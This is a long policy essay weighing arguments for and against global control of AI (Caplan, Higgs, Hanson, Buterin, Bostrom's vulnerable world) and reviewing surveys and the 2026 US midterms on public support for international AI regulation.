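The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that totalitarian governments have rarely been overthrown by their own subjects. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened after a leader died and his successors believed in the system less, and the example of richer, freer countries encouraged their doubts. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no prosperous foreign countries to make its leaders doubt the system. New technology might also reduce the risk from succession, by keeping a leader alive longer or by identifying disloyal officials early.

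Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a state would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admitted that he was guessing, but the figures help to show where the disagreement lies.

If a treaty capping AI training had a 2 per cent chance of growing into a world state, it would add about half a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny, using Caplan's last figure of 25 per cent (0.02 times 0.25). Someone who considered such tyranny as bad as extinction should still want the treaty if it cut the risk of extinction by one point. But if the treaty had a 50 per cent chance of growing into a world state, it would add 12.5 points, far more risk than it removed. The case for such a treaty therefore depends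 heavily on how often limited powers grow.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, studied that question within one country. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that crises had ratcheted up the size and power of American government. In a war or depression the public demands action, and officials take new powers. Afterwards they give up some but seldom all, because the agencies and the people they benefit want to keep the rest, and the public has got used to more government. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to deal with Germany, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks. Employers began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 and still do. The emergency laws that trouble Cremer and Kemp fit the same pattern.

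Wartime expansions of government are sometimes reversed. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for a few wartime purposes, and by 1950 dozens of agencies were using them. Then a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The judges who heard his case in 1951 criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and a newly elected government abolished the cards in 1952. It took independent courts and an election to reverse this wartime power, and critics of a world state doubt that it would have either.

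### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

Bostrom said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he thought people already knew them. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with this omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that if Bostrom was going to look for new reasons to want more governance in the far future, somebody should look equally hard for new reasons to want less.

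He also questioned the popular belief that technology keeps making it easier for a few people to do enormous damage. He had not seen a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He added a comment from Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who had compared weapons using a lethality index. The AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb came out about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader objected that someone who steals a bomb doesn't have to pay for the team that built it.

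Hanson's point is a good reply to anyone who claims that the danger is already rising. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose black ball is a single future invention, because the measured danger could stay flat until somebody made it. But then the case for worldwide policing has to rest on imagined examples. Hanson compares this to the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can support either more government or less, and he doubts that anyone can weigh them well. He would prefer to improve how institutions make decisions before giving them more to decide. He wrote before today's AI systems existed, so someone would have to repeat the measurements with them.

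### Washington's objection

The US government opposes global control on grounds of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". At the time, the UN had agreed only to set up a scientific panel and a yearly discussion on AI, neither of which can give orders to governments.

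The administration does want some international controls. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification. The government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 asked allies to match American export controls on chips and proposed penalties for countries that sold the restricted technology. The administration evidently objects to a body that could restrict American access to technology, but accepts rules that restrict other countries' access.

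Its position had changed little by late 2026, despite the new dialogue with China. Kratsios had repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi that February.

### What the critics would do instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) his examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. If an uncooperative state let a dangerous virus escape, air filters would protect everyone who had installed them, and nobody would have needed that state's permission. But the defence has to arrive in time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first well-tested vaccines until that December, and many poor countries waited much longer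 for doses.

Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of decentralised defence, keeps a deliberately crude form of global control in reserve in case a superintelligent AI proves impossible to defend against. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need a new authorisation each week from several international bodies, which could authorise only all the chips or none, so that they could not favour one company.

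National rules are easier to repeal than a treaty, and voters know whom to blame for them, but they apply only within one country. If America restrains its companies and China does not, America falls behind and the danger remains. Thiel made this complaint about the pope, but it is an objection only to one-sided restraint. Someone who thinks some restraint is necessary could take it as a reason for mutual limits with inspections. Without such an agreement, a state that feels threatened by another's programme has to rely on pressure or force. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a nuclear weapon in secret.

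The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, favoured many overlapping authorities. In her 2009 paper *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, she argued that cities, regions and companies could act without waiting for a global treaty. They could try different measures, copy the ones that worked, and build trust. She acknowledged that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, or leave the effort to others.

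Her approach suits climate change because emissions add up, so a cut in one country helps even if other countries do nothing. But a single country can start a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, even if every other country runs its laboratories carefully. Overlapping authorities might make it harder to hide work on such a pathogen, since chipmakers, insurers, scientific journals and neighbouring governments could each notice something and refuse to help, but they could not force the state to stop.

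### Between one world and none

The 1946 film was wrong to present world government and nuclear destruction as the only possible outcomes. Eighty years later, neither has happened, and Thiel can fairly cite this as proof that a third way was possible. But the third way included a limited control regime, along with deterrence and a lot of luck. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without gaining a police force or the power to tax. Such bodies have usually had too little power over unwilling states. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the inspectors could not make it stay.

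The European Union grew from a 1951 treaty on coal and steel into a union with a shared currency and a parliament. Its founders intended something like this, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, called the original plan a first step towards a European federation. Britain was still able to leave. People who fear that global control of AI would expand in the same way could ask for a narrow mandate, an expiry date and a right to withdraw. But the state that most needs watching could also use that right to leave.

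How closely people would be watched also depends on what inspectors would have to look for. Tracking large numbers of specialised chips from a few factories is different from the monitoring of keystrokes that Thiel imagines. The draft treaty whose monitoring starts at 16 chips comes closer to it, and controls would come closer still if an ordinary computer were enough to develop the technology.

Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power. A company or government that built the first superintelligence might use it to overrule everyone else without any treaty, as advocates of pivotal acts propose. Earlier tyrants needed soldiers and policemen, who sometimes refused to shoot. AI could do much of their work, which would remove that check. Caplan's argument therefore does not automatically support leaving AI alone.

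### Evidence that could change minds

A good first step would be to compile Hanson's missing data series, an estimate of how much harm a small group with a fixed budget could do in each decade. Researchers could also test whether current AI systems raise the figure. A steep rise would strengthen the case for control.

Historians could test whether the ratchet applies to international bodies, as Higgs did for the US federal government, by recording each power that members gave an inspectorate, whether the inspectorate came to use it for new purposes, and whether anyone managed to take it back. If most such bodies outgrew their mandates, a 2 per cent chance of a treaty becoming a world state would look too low. Buterin's defensive approach becomes more credible if the time between a new kind of attack and the arrival of protection for most of the people exposed to it keeps shrinking.

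Thiel's comparison with East Germany looks exaggerated if building a dangerous AI continues to require a lot of computing power, but it becomes fairer the further that requirement falls.

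## What surveys show about support for international control of AI

The dispute between the four positions depends partly on whether most people want international control of AI, which surveys can help to settle. People who would hide a plan, or arrange it quietly, usually assume that voters would reject it. There is much less reason for secrecy if most people already support such control, but if they don't, a government that asks for consent first may not get it.

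*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey firm Dynata collected the answers in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4.

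Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. Participants chose between proposals that varied at random in whether the rules were meant to protect people's safety or promote technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international. In one pair, the first proposal had governments write national rules to protect people from AI harms, and the second had technology firms write international rules to promote innovation.

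Someone who picks the first proposal might like safety, government or national rules, and a single choice doesn't show which. But each respondent judged nine pairs, and across all the pairs, international proposals came with safety as often as with innovation. If people chose international proposals more often, it must have been because they were international.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about 56 per cent of the time compared with 44. Their preference for international over national rules was smaller, at roughly 3 points.

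Both figures slightly understate the preference, because the two proposals matched on any given feature in about 43 per cent of pairs, where that feature could not affect the choice. If safety is chosen half the time in matching pairs and 56 per cent of the time overall, it must be chosen about 61 per cent of the time in pairs where the proposals differed on it, since 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.61 is about 0.56. The same calculation gives about 53 per cent for international rules and 47 per cent for national ones.

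The 53 to 47 lead for international rules is small, and it varied with the order of the questions. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Their preference for international rules was nearly 3 points stronger on the last subject than on the first, a difference about as large as the average preference itself.

The proposals also barely explained what "international level" meant, which could be anything from shared standards to a treaty with inspections. However, when people rated each proposal separately, even those with less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so many who prefer national rules might put up with international ones.

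### The two publics that matter most

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Any serious limit on AI training would have to include the United States and China, but American respondents showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

The contrast is sharper for military AI. Across the whole sample, people leaned further towards international rules for warfare than for work or policing, presumably because one country's weapons threaten others. But respondents in China strongly preferred national rules for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where public preferences also tend to follow a country's competitive position, since people in leading countries have more to lose from shared rules.

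Americans' answers depend heavily on what the question is about. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed a RAND panel of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Asked to rate how important it was that a responsible body oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent gave at least 6 out of 10, and 48 per cent gave a 10.

Respondents no longer agreed when they had to choose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an overseer, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. A government-business partnership could be entirely American, so this result doesn't show majority support for international control. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some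 people who chose it may have been sure that they trusted nobody on the list.

The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 per cent higher for each extra point of importance that a respondent gave to monitoring. The odds of choosing the US government were about 14 per cent higher for each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, but the odds of choosing the multinational option were no higher. Stressing the danger of AI in Chinese hands may therefore lead Americans to support a US overseer rather than an international one.

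*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Those who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted nearly all of these institutions more, including the rival government.

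These views are compatible. An American may want rules that apply everywhere because an AI built abroad could harm her, prefer a partnership of several governments to any single overseer, and still distrust the Chinese government more than any other. But when she hears "multinational partnership", she may imagine the United States working with Britain and Japan, whereas a cap on AI training would have to bind China.

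Someone who distrusts China may still support a treaty. Governments send inspectors to one another's sites because they don't take each other's word, so she might insist on more inspections. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not mention inspectors, so their results can't show whether adding them would win over people who distrust China or put them off.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The polls that followed the warnings from AI companies in September 2026 found widespread worry, but they mostly asked about slowing AI down, without saying which countries would take part.

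Politico commissioned the firm Public First to poll adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, and published the results in September. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing because the benefits would be significant. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the United Kingdom, and between 30 and 40 per cent in each country wanted to continue. Support for a pause was therefore about half, although the Digi24 article describes it as a majority. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

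The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled Americans in October. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The article does not give the sample size or exact interview dates.

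Two other American polls seem to conflict on a ban. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's newly announced bill to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with 63 per cent support among Republicans. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, was that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

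The two results may differ because respondents were given different choices. Someone who can only support or oppose a bill may support it because they think something should be done, while someone who is also offered a slowdown may choose that instead. The Sanders and Casar bill is also a proposed national law, and neither result measures support for a treaty under which foreign inspectors visit American data centres.

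*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, included a question about treaties. 55 per cent supported international coordination and 26 per cent opposed it. In the report, this means coordinating standards *with allies*, which leaves out China. Even so, it had the least support among both Democrats (55 per cent) and Republicans (49 per cent) of the fifteen measures on which the institute compared the parties. Export controls aimed at adversaries had more support from both, at 61 and 72 per cent respectively. Americans appear more willing to keep AI from rivals than to share control of it, even with allies.

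### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. Support was highest for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation at all, and lowest for national-security testing by the government. The institute presents the results as proof that support holds when the wording changes, but the policies also differed, so wording does not explain all of the 19-point range.

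A cleaner test keeps one option the same and changes only what it competes against. The institute did this twice.

| Option | Alternative | Chose the option | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban data centres locally | Allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
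| The same local ban | Allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

In two days of interviews, about three in five voters supported a ban on more powerful AI, but support fell by 42 percentage points, to about one in five, when people could choose safety standards instead. A campaigner and an industry lobbyist could each quote an accurate figure from these interviews to support opposite claims about whether voters want a ban.

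Measured support also depends on whether a question asks people to agree with a statement or to choose between options. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, this is close to the ban that only 21 per cent chose over standards. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and they do not have to give anything up to do so. The standards option also promised guardrails against AI evading human control, so respondents may have thought they could have safety without a ban.

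This makes it harder to interpret the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The poll shows that most Americans find the idea acceptable, but not that they would choose it over a milder law presented as removing the same danger. Opponents of a ban would certainly propose such a law.

Answers to questions about competition also seem to depend on the scale offered. Sargent and colleagues found that 72 per cent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults in June, used labelled answers, and 43 per cent called US leadership extremely or very important, while 34 per cent called it somewhat important. Opinion may have changed in the fifteen months between the surveys, but much of the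 gap probably comes from the difference in scales, because people who think leadership is somewhat important might well rate it 6 or 7.

Who is surveyed can affect the results as much as what they are asked. The AI Policy Institute used panels that people choose to join, and found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those over 64. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a panel recruited by random sampling, found nearly the reverse. In its summer survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, against 30 per cent of those over 64. The AP-NORC poll also found more worry among the young. Young people who join paid survey panels are often unusual or careless respondents, which could explain the difference. Dynata's panels have a similar weakness. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey,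 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### Support for a world government

For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries about world government, the most ambitious form of control. They randomly varied how they described it. People preferred a democratic world government that dealt only with global problems, such as climate change, to one whose form and powers were unspecified. A majority supported the democratic, limited version in most of the countries, but not in the United States.

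As with AI rules, Americans, who have the most power to give up, are among the least willing to share it. The experiment also bears on Thiel's fear that frightened people will accept a world state. Many people say they would accept a world government, but they favour one with elections and a short list of tasks, so their answers don't show support for one that reads everybody's keystrokes.

### How firmly people hold these views

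A poll gives the same weight to someone who has worried about AI for years and someone who first thought about it during the interview. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres in their area. A correlation of 0.55 means the earlier answers account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the later ones.

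Some people had changed their minds. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent in those four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely moved, from 65 to 68 per cent. So the public's general wish for regulation is steady, even if individuals' views on AI are less so.

Opinions about institutions are less developed. When the center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, a third of respondents were unsure. Americans' views on an international inspectorate are likely to be even less firm. People without a firm view may accept what their leaders propose, but opponents could persuade them just as easily.

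Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that people feared AI because they had heard frightening stories but not yet felt the benefits, and that this would change with experience. The Annenberg figures partly support him. Among people who never used AI, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users, though heavy users may have liked AI better to begin with. But 63 per cent of heavy users still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60 per cent opposed a data centre near them. Even if using AI makes people more optimistic about it, it may not make them much less willing to regulate it.

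### What happens when control has a price

Most poll questions about control don't mention what people would have to give up for it. The Politico poll is a partial exception, because respondents were asked whether they would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53 per cent said yes. Nearly half of Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks.

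This question may underestimate support for a treaty, because it concerns restraint by one country alone. A Trump voter who rejects unilateral restraint could still support a limit that also bound China. But he would have to believe China was keeping its promise, and Li's results suggest many Americans would find that difficult.

Research on climate agreements gives a better idea of how a stated cost affects support. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) ran a conjoint experiment on the design of a climate treaty in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support fell as the monthly cost to households rose, and it increased when more countries took part. If AI is similar, a treaty that includes China could be more popular than one among allies, despite the distrust, provided it does not seem expensive.

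The obvious drawback of limiting AI is lost medical progress. The Annenberg center asked about AI's likely effects in thirteen areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm, by 57 per cent to 16. A campaign against limits could therefore start with medical research.

Industry campaigns can overturn a large lead. In September 2012, a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found that Californians favoured a ballot measure to label genetically modified food by more than two to one. Food and biotechnology companies spent about $45 million against it, warning that groceries would become more expensive, and in November voters rejected it by 51 per cent to 49. A poll lead of 68 to 25 for an AI ban may be no safer, since the industry has not yet run a national campaign against the ban.

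### AI in the November 2026 elections

The 2026 American midterm elections were the first large test of whether opinions about AI change votes. In an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

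Voters can name many major factors, however. In the exit poll results that CBS News (2026) published on election night, about nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to choose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

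Republican voters who opposed data centres generally did not vote on that opinion. Most Republican voters told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but most still voted for Republican candidates, whose party leader had loudly supported building data centres.

Opposition to data centres may still have changed some votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a team of survey researchers, reports their August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres anyway, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. However, people who had already decided to vote Democratic could have adopted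 the view they heard from Democratic candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned on hard lines against data centres.

Campaign spending and election results don't clearly show whether voters want stricter AI rules either. Public First, a political funding network that shares its name with the polling firm, spent over $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. But NDTV Profit points out that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In the competitive races the industry did worse, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super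 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost.

The contest most directly about AI regulation was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and the AI industry group Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The law's popularity and the extra money were not enough to win him the seat, but primary voters also consider candidates' other qualities, so the result doesn't mean they disliked the law.

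Several Democrats still regard the results as an instruction from voters. Casar called them an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Voters came closest to deciding directly on ballot measures. They approved 40 of the 41 that restricted data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio, according to researchers in Talking Points Memo. Voters consented to these restrictions in the strict sense, even though the president had told them that places without data centres could expect crime and squalor.

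But they consented to something different from a global control regime. When the same researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the price of electricity or water. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A company can satisfy most of the other opponents by building its data centre in another state or country, where it can still train the same system on the same chips.

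## Why proposals for global control are misheard or distrusted

Few people will read a treaty on AI. Most will hear about it from a headline, a politician or somebody they follow online, and what they hear may differ a lot from the text. But some people who distrust such plans understand them well, and rewording the plans won't win them over.

### Bostrom's freedom tags

In a passage titled "High-tech Panopticon", Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world describes a "freedom tag", a device with a camera and microphone that is worn around the neck. (The original panopticon was a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate.) Software looks for suspicious behaviour and sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world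 would cost less than 1 per cent of its GDP.

Bostrom explains in a note that he made the system's name sound Orwellian on purpose, to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. He also writes that he does not judge whether the arguments for surveillance outweigh those against it.

He presented the idea in April 2019 in *How civilization could destroy itself*, a conversation with the head of TED. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he suggested calling the necklace a freedom tag "to make it go down better", and the audience laughed. A little later he stressed that mass surveillance and global governance both carried "massive risks".

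Futurism reported that Bostrom argues mass surveillance "will be necessary". Business Insider's *An Oxford philosopher who's inspired Elon Musk thinks mass surveillance might be* (2019) claimed that he thought the ends might justify the means, and supported this with his remark that people seem "kind of doomed anyway". In the transcript, he makes that remark near the end, while talking about growing old. Oxford's student newspaper ran an article headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in which Bostrom says that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

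All three articles quoted Bostrom's warning about the risks, but a camera necklace is much easier to remember than the conditions attached to it. He also proposed at TED that four or five places in the world should make synthetic DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. None of the articles mentioned this more modest idea.

Critics and defenders of Bostrom still disagree about whether the press misread him. Cremer and Kemp wrote that his paper argues for the need for extreme surveillance, and one reader called this misleading because it left out the paper's hedging. Another participant in the discussion replied that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the top, and that what mattered was how readers would take the paper. This participant also complained that Bostrom's interviews had made "turnkey totalitarianism" their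 centrepiece.

In the paper, Bostrom uses "turnkey totalitarianism" as a warning. He writes that building a system for it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key, but that the risk might be worth accepting. The description of his appearance on Sam Harris's podcast, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on Sam Harris podcast*, instead mentions "the possible need for" turnkey totalitarianism. The phrase does not appear in the TED transcript, and only a small part of that conversation is about surveillance. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that a worldwide surveillance state nobody could overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

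People who say that Bostrom wants everyone to wear a tag have misread him. They could fairly say that his argument makes such surveillance easier to justify, because he writes that his hypothesis should make people look more favourably on policies that strengthen these powers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to the idea without settling what he intended, and points, much as Buterin does, to defences such as cheap vaccines.

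### When advice sounds like an order

Bostrom described something extreme and people overlooked his qualifications. Governments have had similar trouble with texts that contain nothing extreme at all.

In June 1992, 178 governments adopted Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development, at a United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its 40 chapters are non-binding advice, and one asks local authorities to consult their residents and draw up their own plans. About twenty years later, conservative activists in the United States began saying at planning meetings that the UN was using bicycle lanes and dense housing to abolish private property. In 2012 the Republican Party's platform rejected Agenda 21 as a threat to American sovereignty, and Alabama barred state and local bodies from adopting policies traceable to it that infringed property rights without due process. Missouri's legislature passed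 a similar bill in 2013, but the governor vetoed it.

In a 2012 poll for the American Planning Association, only 6 per cent of respondents opposed Agenda 21, and 85 per cent said they didn't know enough about it to have an opinion. The small group of opponents could still get a law passed, because hardly anybody cared enough to defend the document.

The claim that the UN could take people's land under Agenda 21 was false. But hundreds of American towns and counties had joined an international association that promoted the plan. The Senate never voted on it because it was not a treaty. A local planning board may still follow nonbinding advice, and a homeowner who then can't build a garage has good reason to ask who approved the idea.

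The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a larger version of this dispute after the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were negotiating a new pandemic agreement and, separately, amendments to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks. Opponents claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. In Britain, more than 150,000 people petitioned the government to hold a referendum before signing a pandemic treaty.

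The agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 gives the WHO no such powers. Cliffipedia's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* notes that the agreement denies the organisation "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national policy. But the agreement also calls the WHO the "directing and co-ordinating authority" in a pandemic, a phrase from the organisation's constitution. Somebody who sees only that phrase could easily conclude that the WHO can give orders to governments.

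Earlier drafts justified some of the fear. In 2022, one proposed amendment to the health regulations would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations, and another would have committed states to following them. Negotiators dropped both. The final amendments, adopted in 2024, applied automatically to every state that did not reject them within a fixed period. WHO declarations can also have practical effects without binding anyone. In 2009, the WHO's declaration of an influenza pandemic activated vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance.

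Supporters sometimes made their own case harder to accept. The O'Neill Institute's *Sovereignty Implications of a Pandemic Instrument* (2022) observes that it is hard to persuade governments "to give up aspects of sovereignty". That describes treaties accurately, but it sounds worse to voters than to lawyers. Governments also adopted the agreement before settling important matters. The WHO's resolution (2025) asked a working group to propose how the financing arrangements would operate, and the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens were still unfinished. People therefore could not find out in full what their country would eventually have to pay or share.

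In the main committee vote, 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Slovakia. The United States did not vote. President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO four months earlier, so better wording would probably not have kept the country in. The United States and Italy both rejected the amended health regulations in July 2025, and the amendments took effect for most other members two months later.

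### When the messenger stands to gain

People also judge a rule by who is asking for it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for groups that want the same rule for different reasons. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because they had the trade to themselves on those days.

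AI companies have attracted this suspicion since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, openly available models. Public distrust of AI developers extends beyond this accusation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of five countries in which 42 per cent of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

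Some evidence supports the suspicion about rivals. A licence takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's, and a limit on new training would protect whichever company had already trained the best model. *Time* also reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation.

But companies that wanted strict rules to shut out rivals would presumably support them when they came up for a vote. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have left most small companies alone, so the large ones evidently saw it mainly as a burden on themselves. Whether a rule favours the leading companies also depends on its details. The draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict further training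 of existing models, which would take away part of those companies' advantage.

A 1966 experiment suggests that self-interested speakers can be convincing when they argue against their own interests. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stricter ones. If that applies to AI, a company's warning should be persuasive when listeners believe the rule it proposes would hurt the company. The company could make this more believable by accepting the rule before its rivals have to, and by publishing what its lobbyists ask for.

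Donors who pay for expertise face a similar problem. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Voters may reasonably want to know when a donor with strong views on AI helps pay a legislator's adviser. But the donor had published its grants, and the organisation that placed the fellows said it did not tell them what to think. Industry also spends heavily to influence the same legislators. The funding is a reason to check the advice and disclose who paid for it, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. ControlAI could have weakened some of the complaints about its bills by naming its donors and its part in the drafting whenever it promoted them.

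### Starting from everyday harms

Even a trusted messenger may fail to persuade people if the danger seems remote. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about jobs, children and relationships. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they admit that nobody has directly tested whether these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

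In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in a test of 18 messages on six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and were among the two weakest themes for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six themes.

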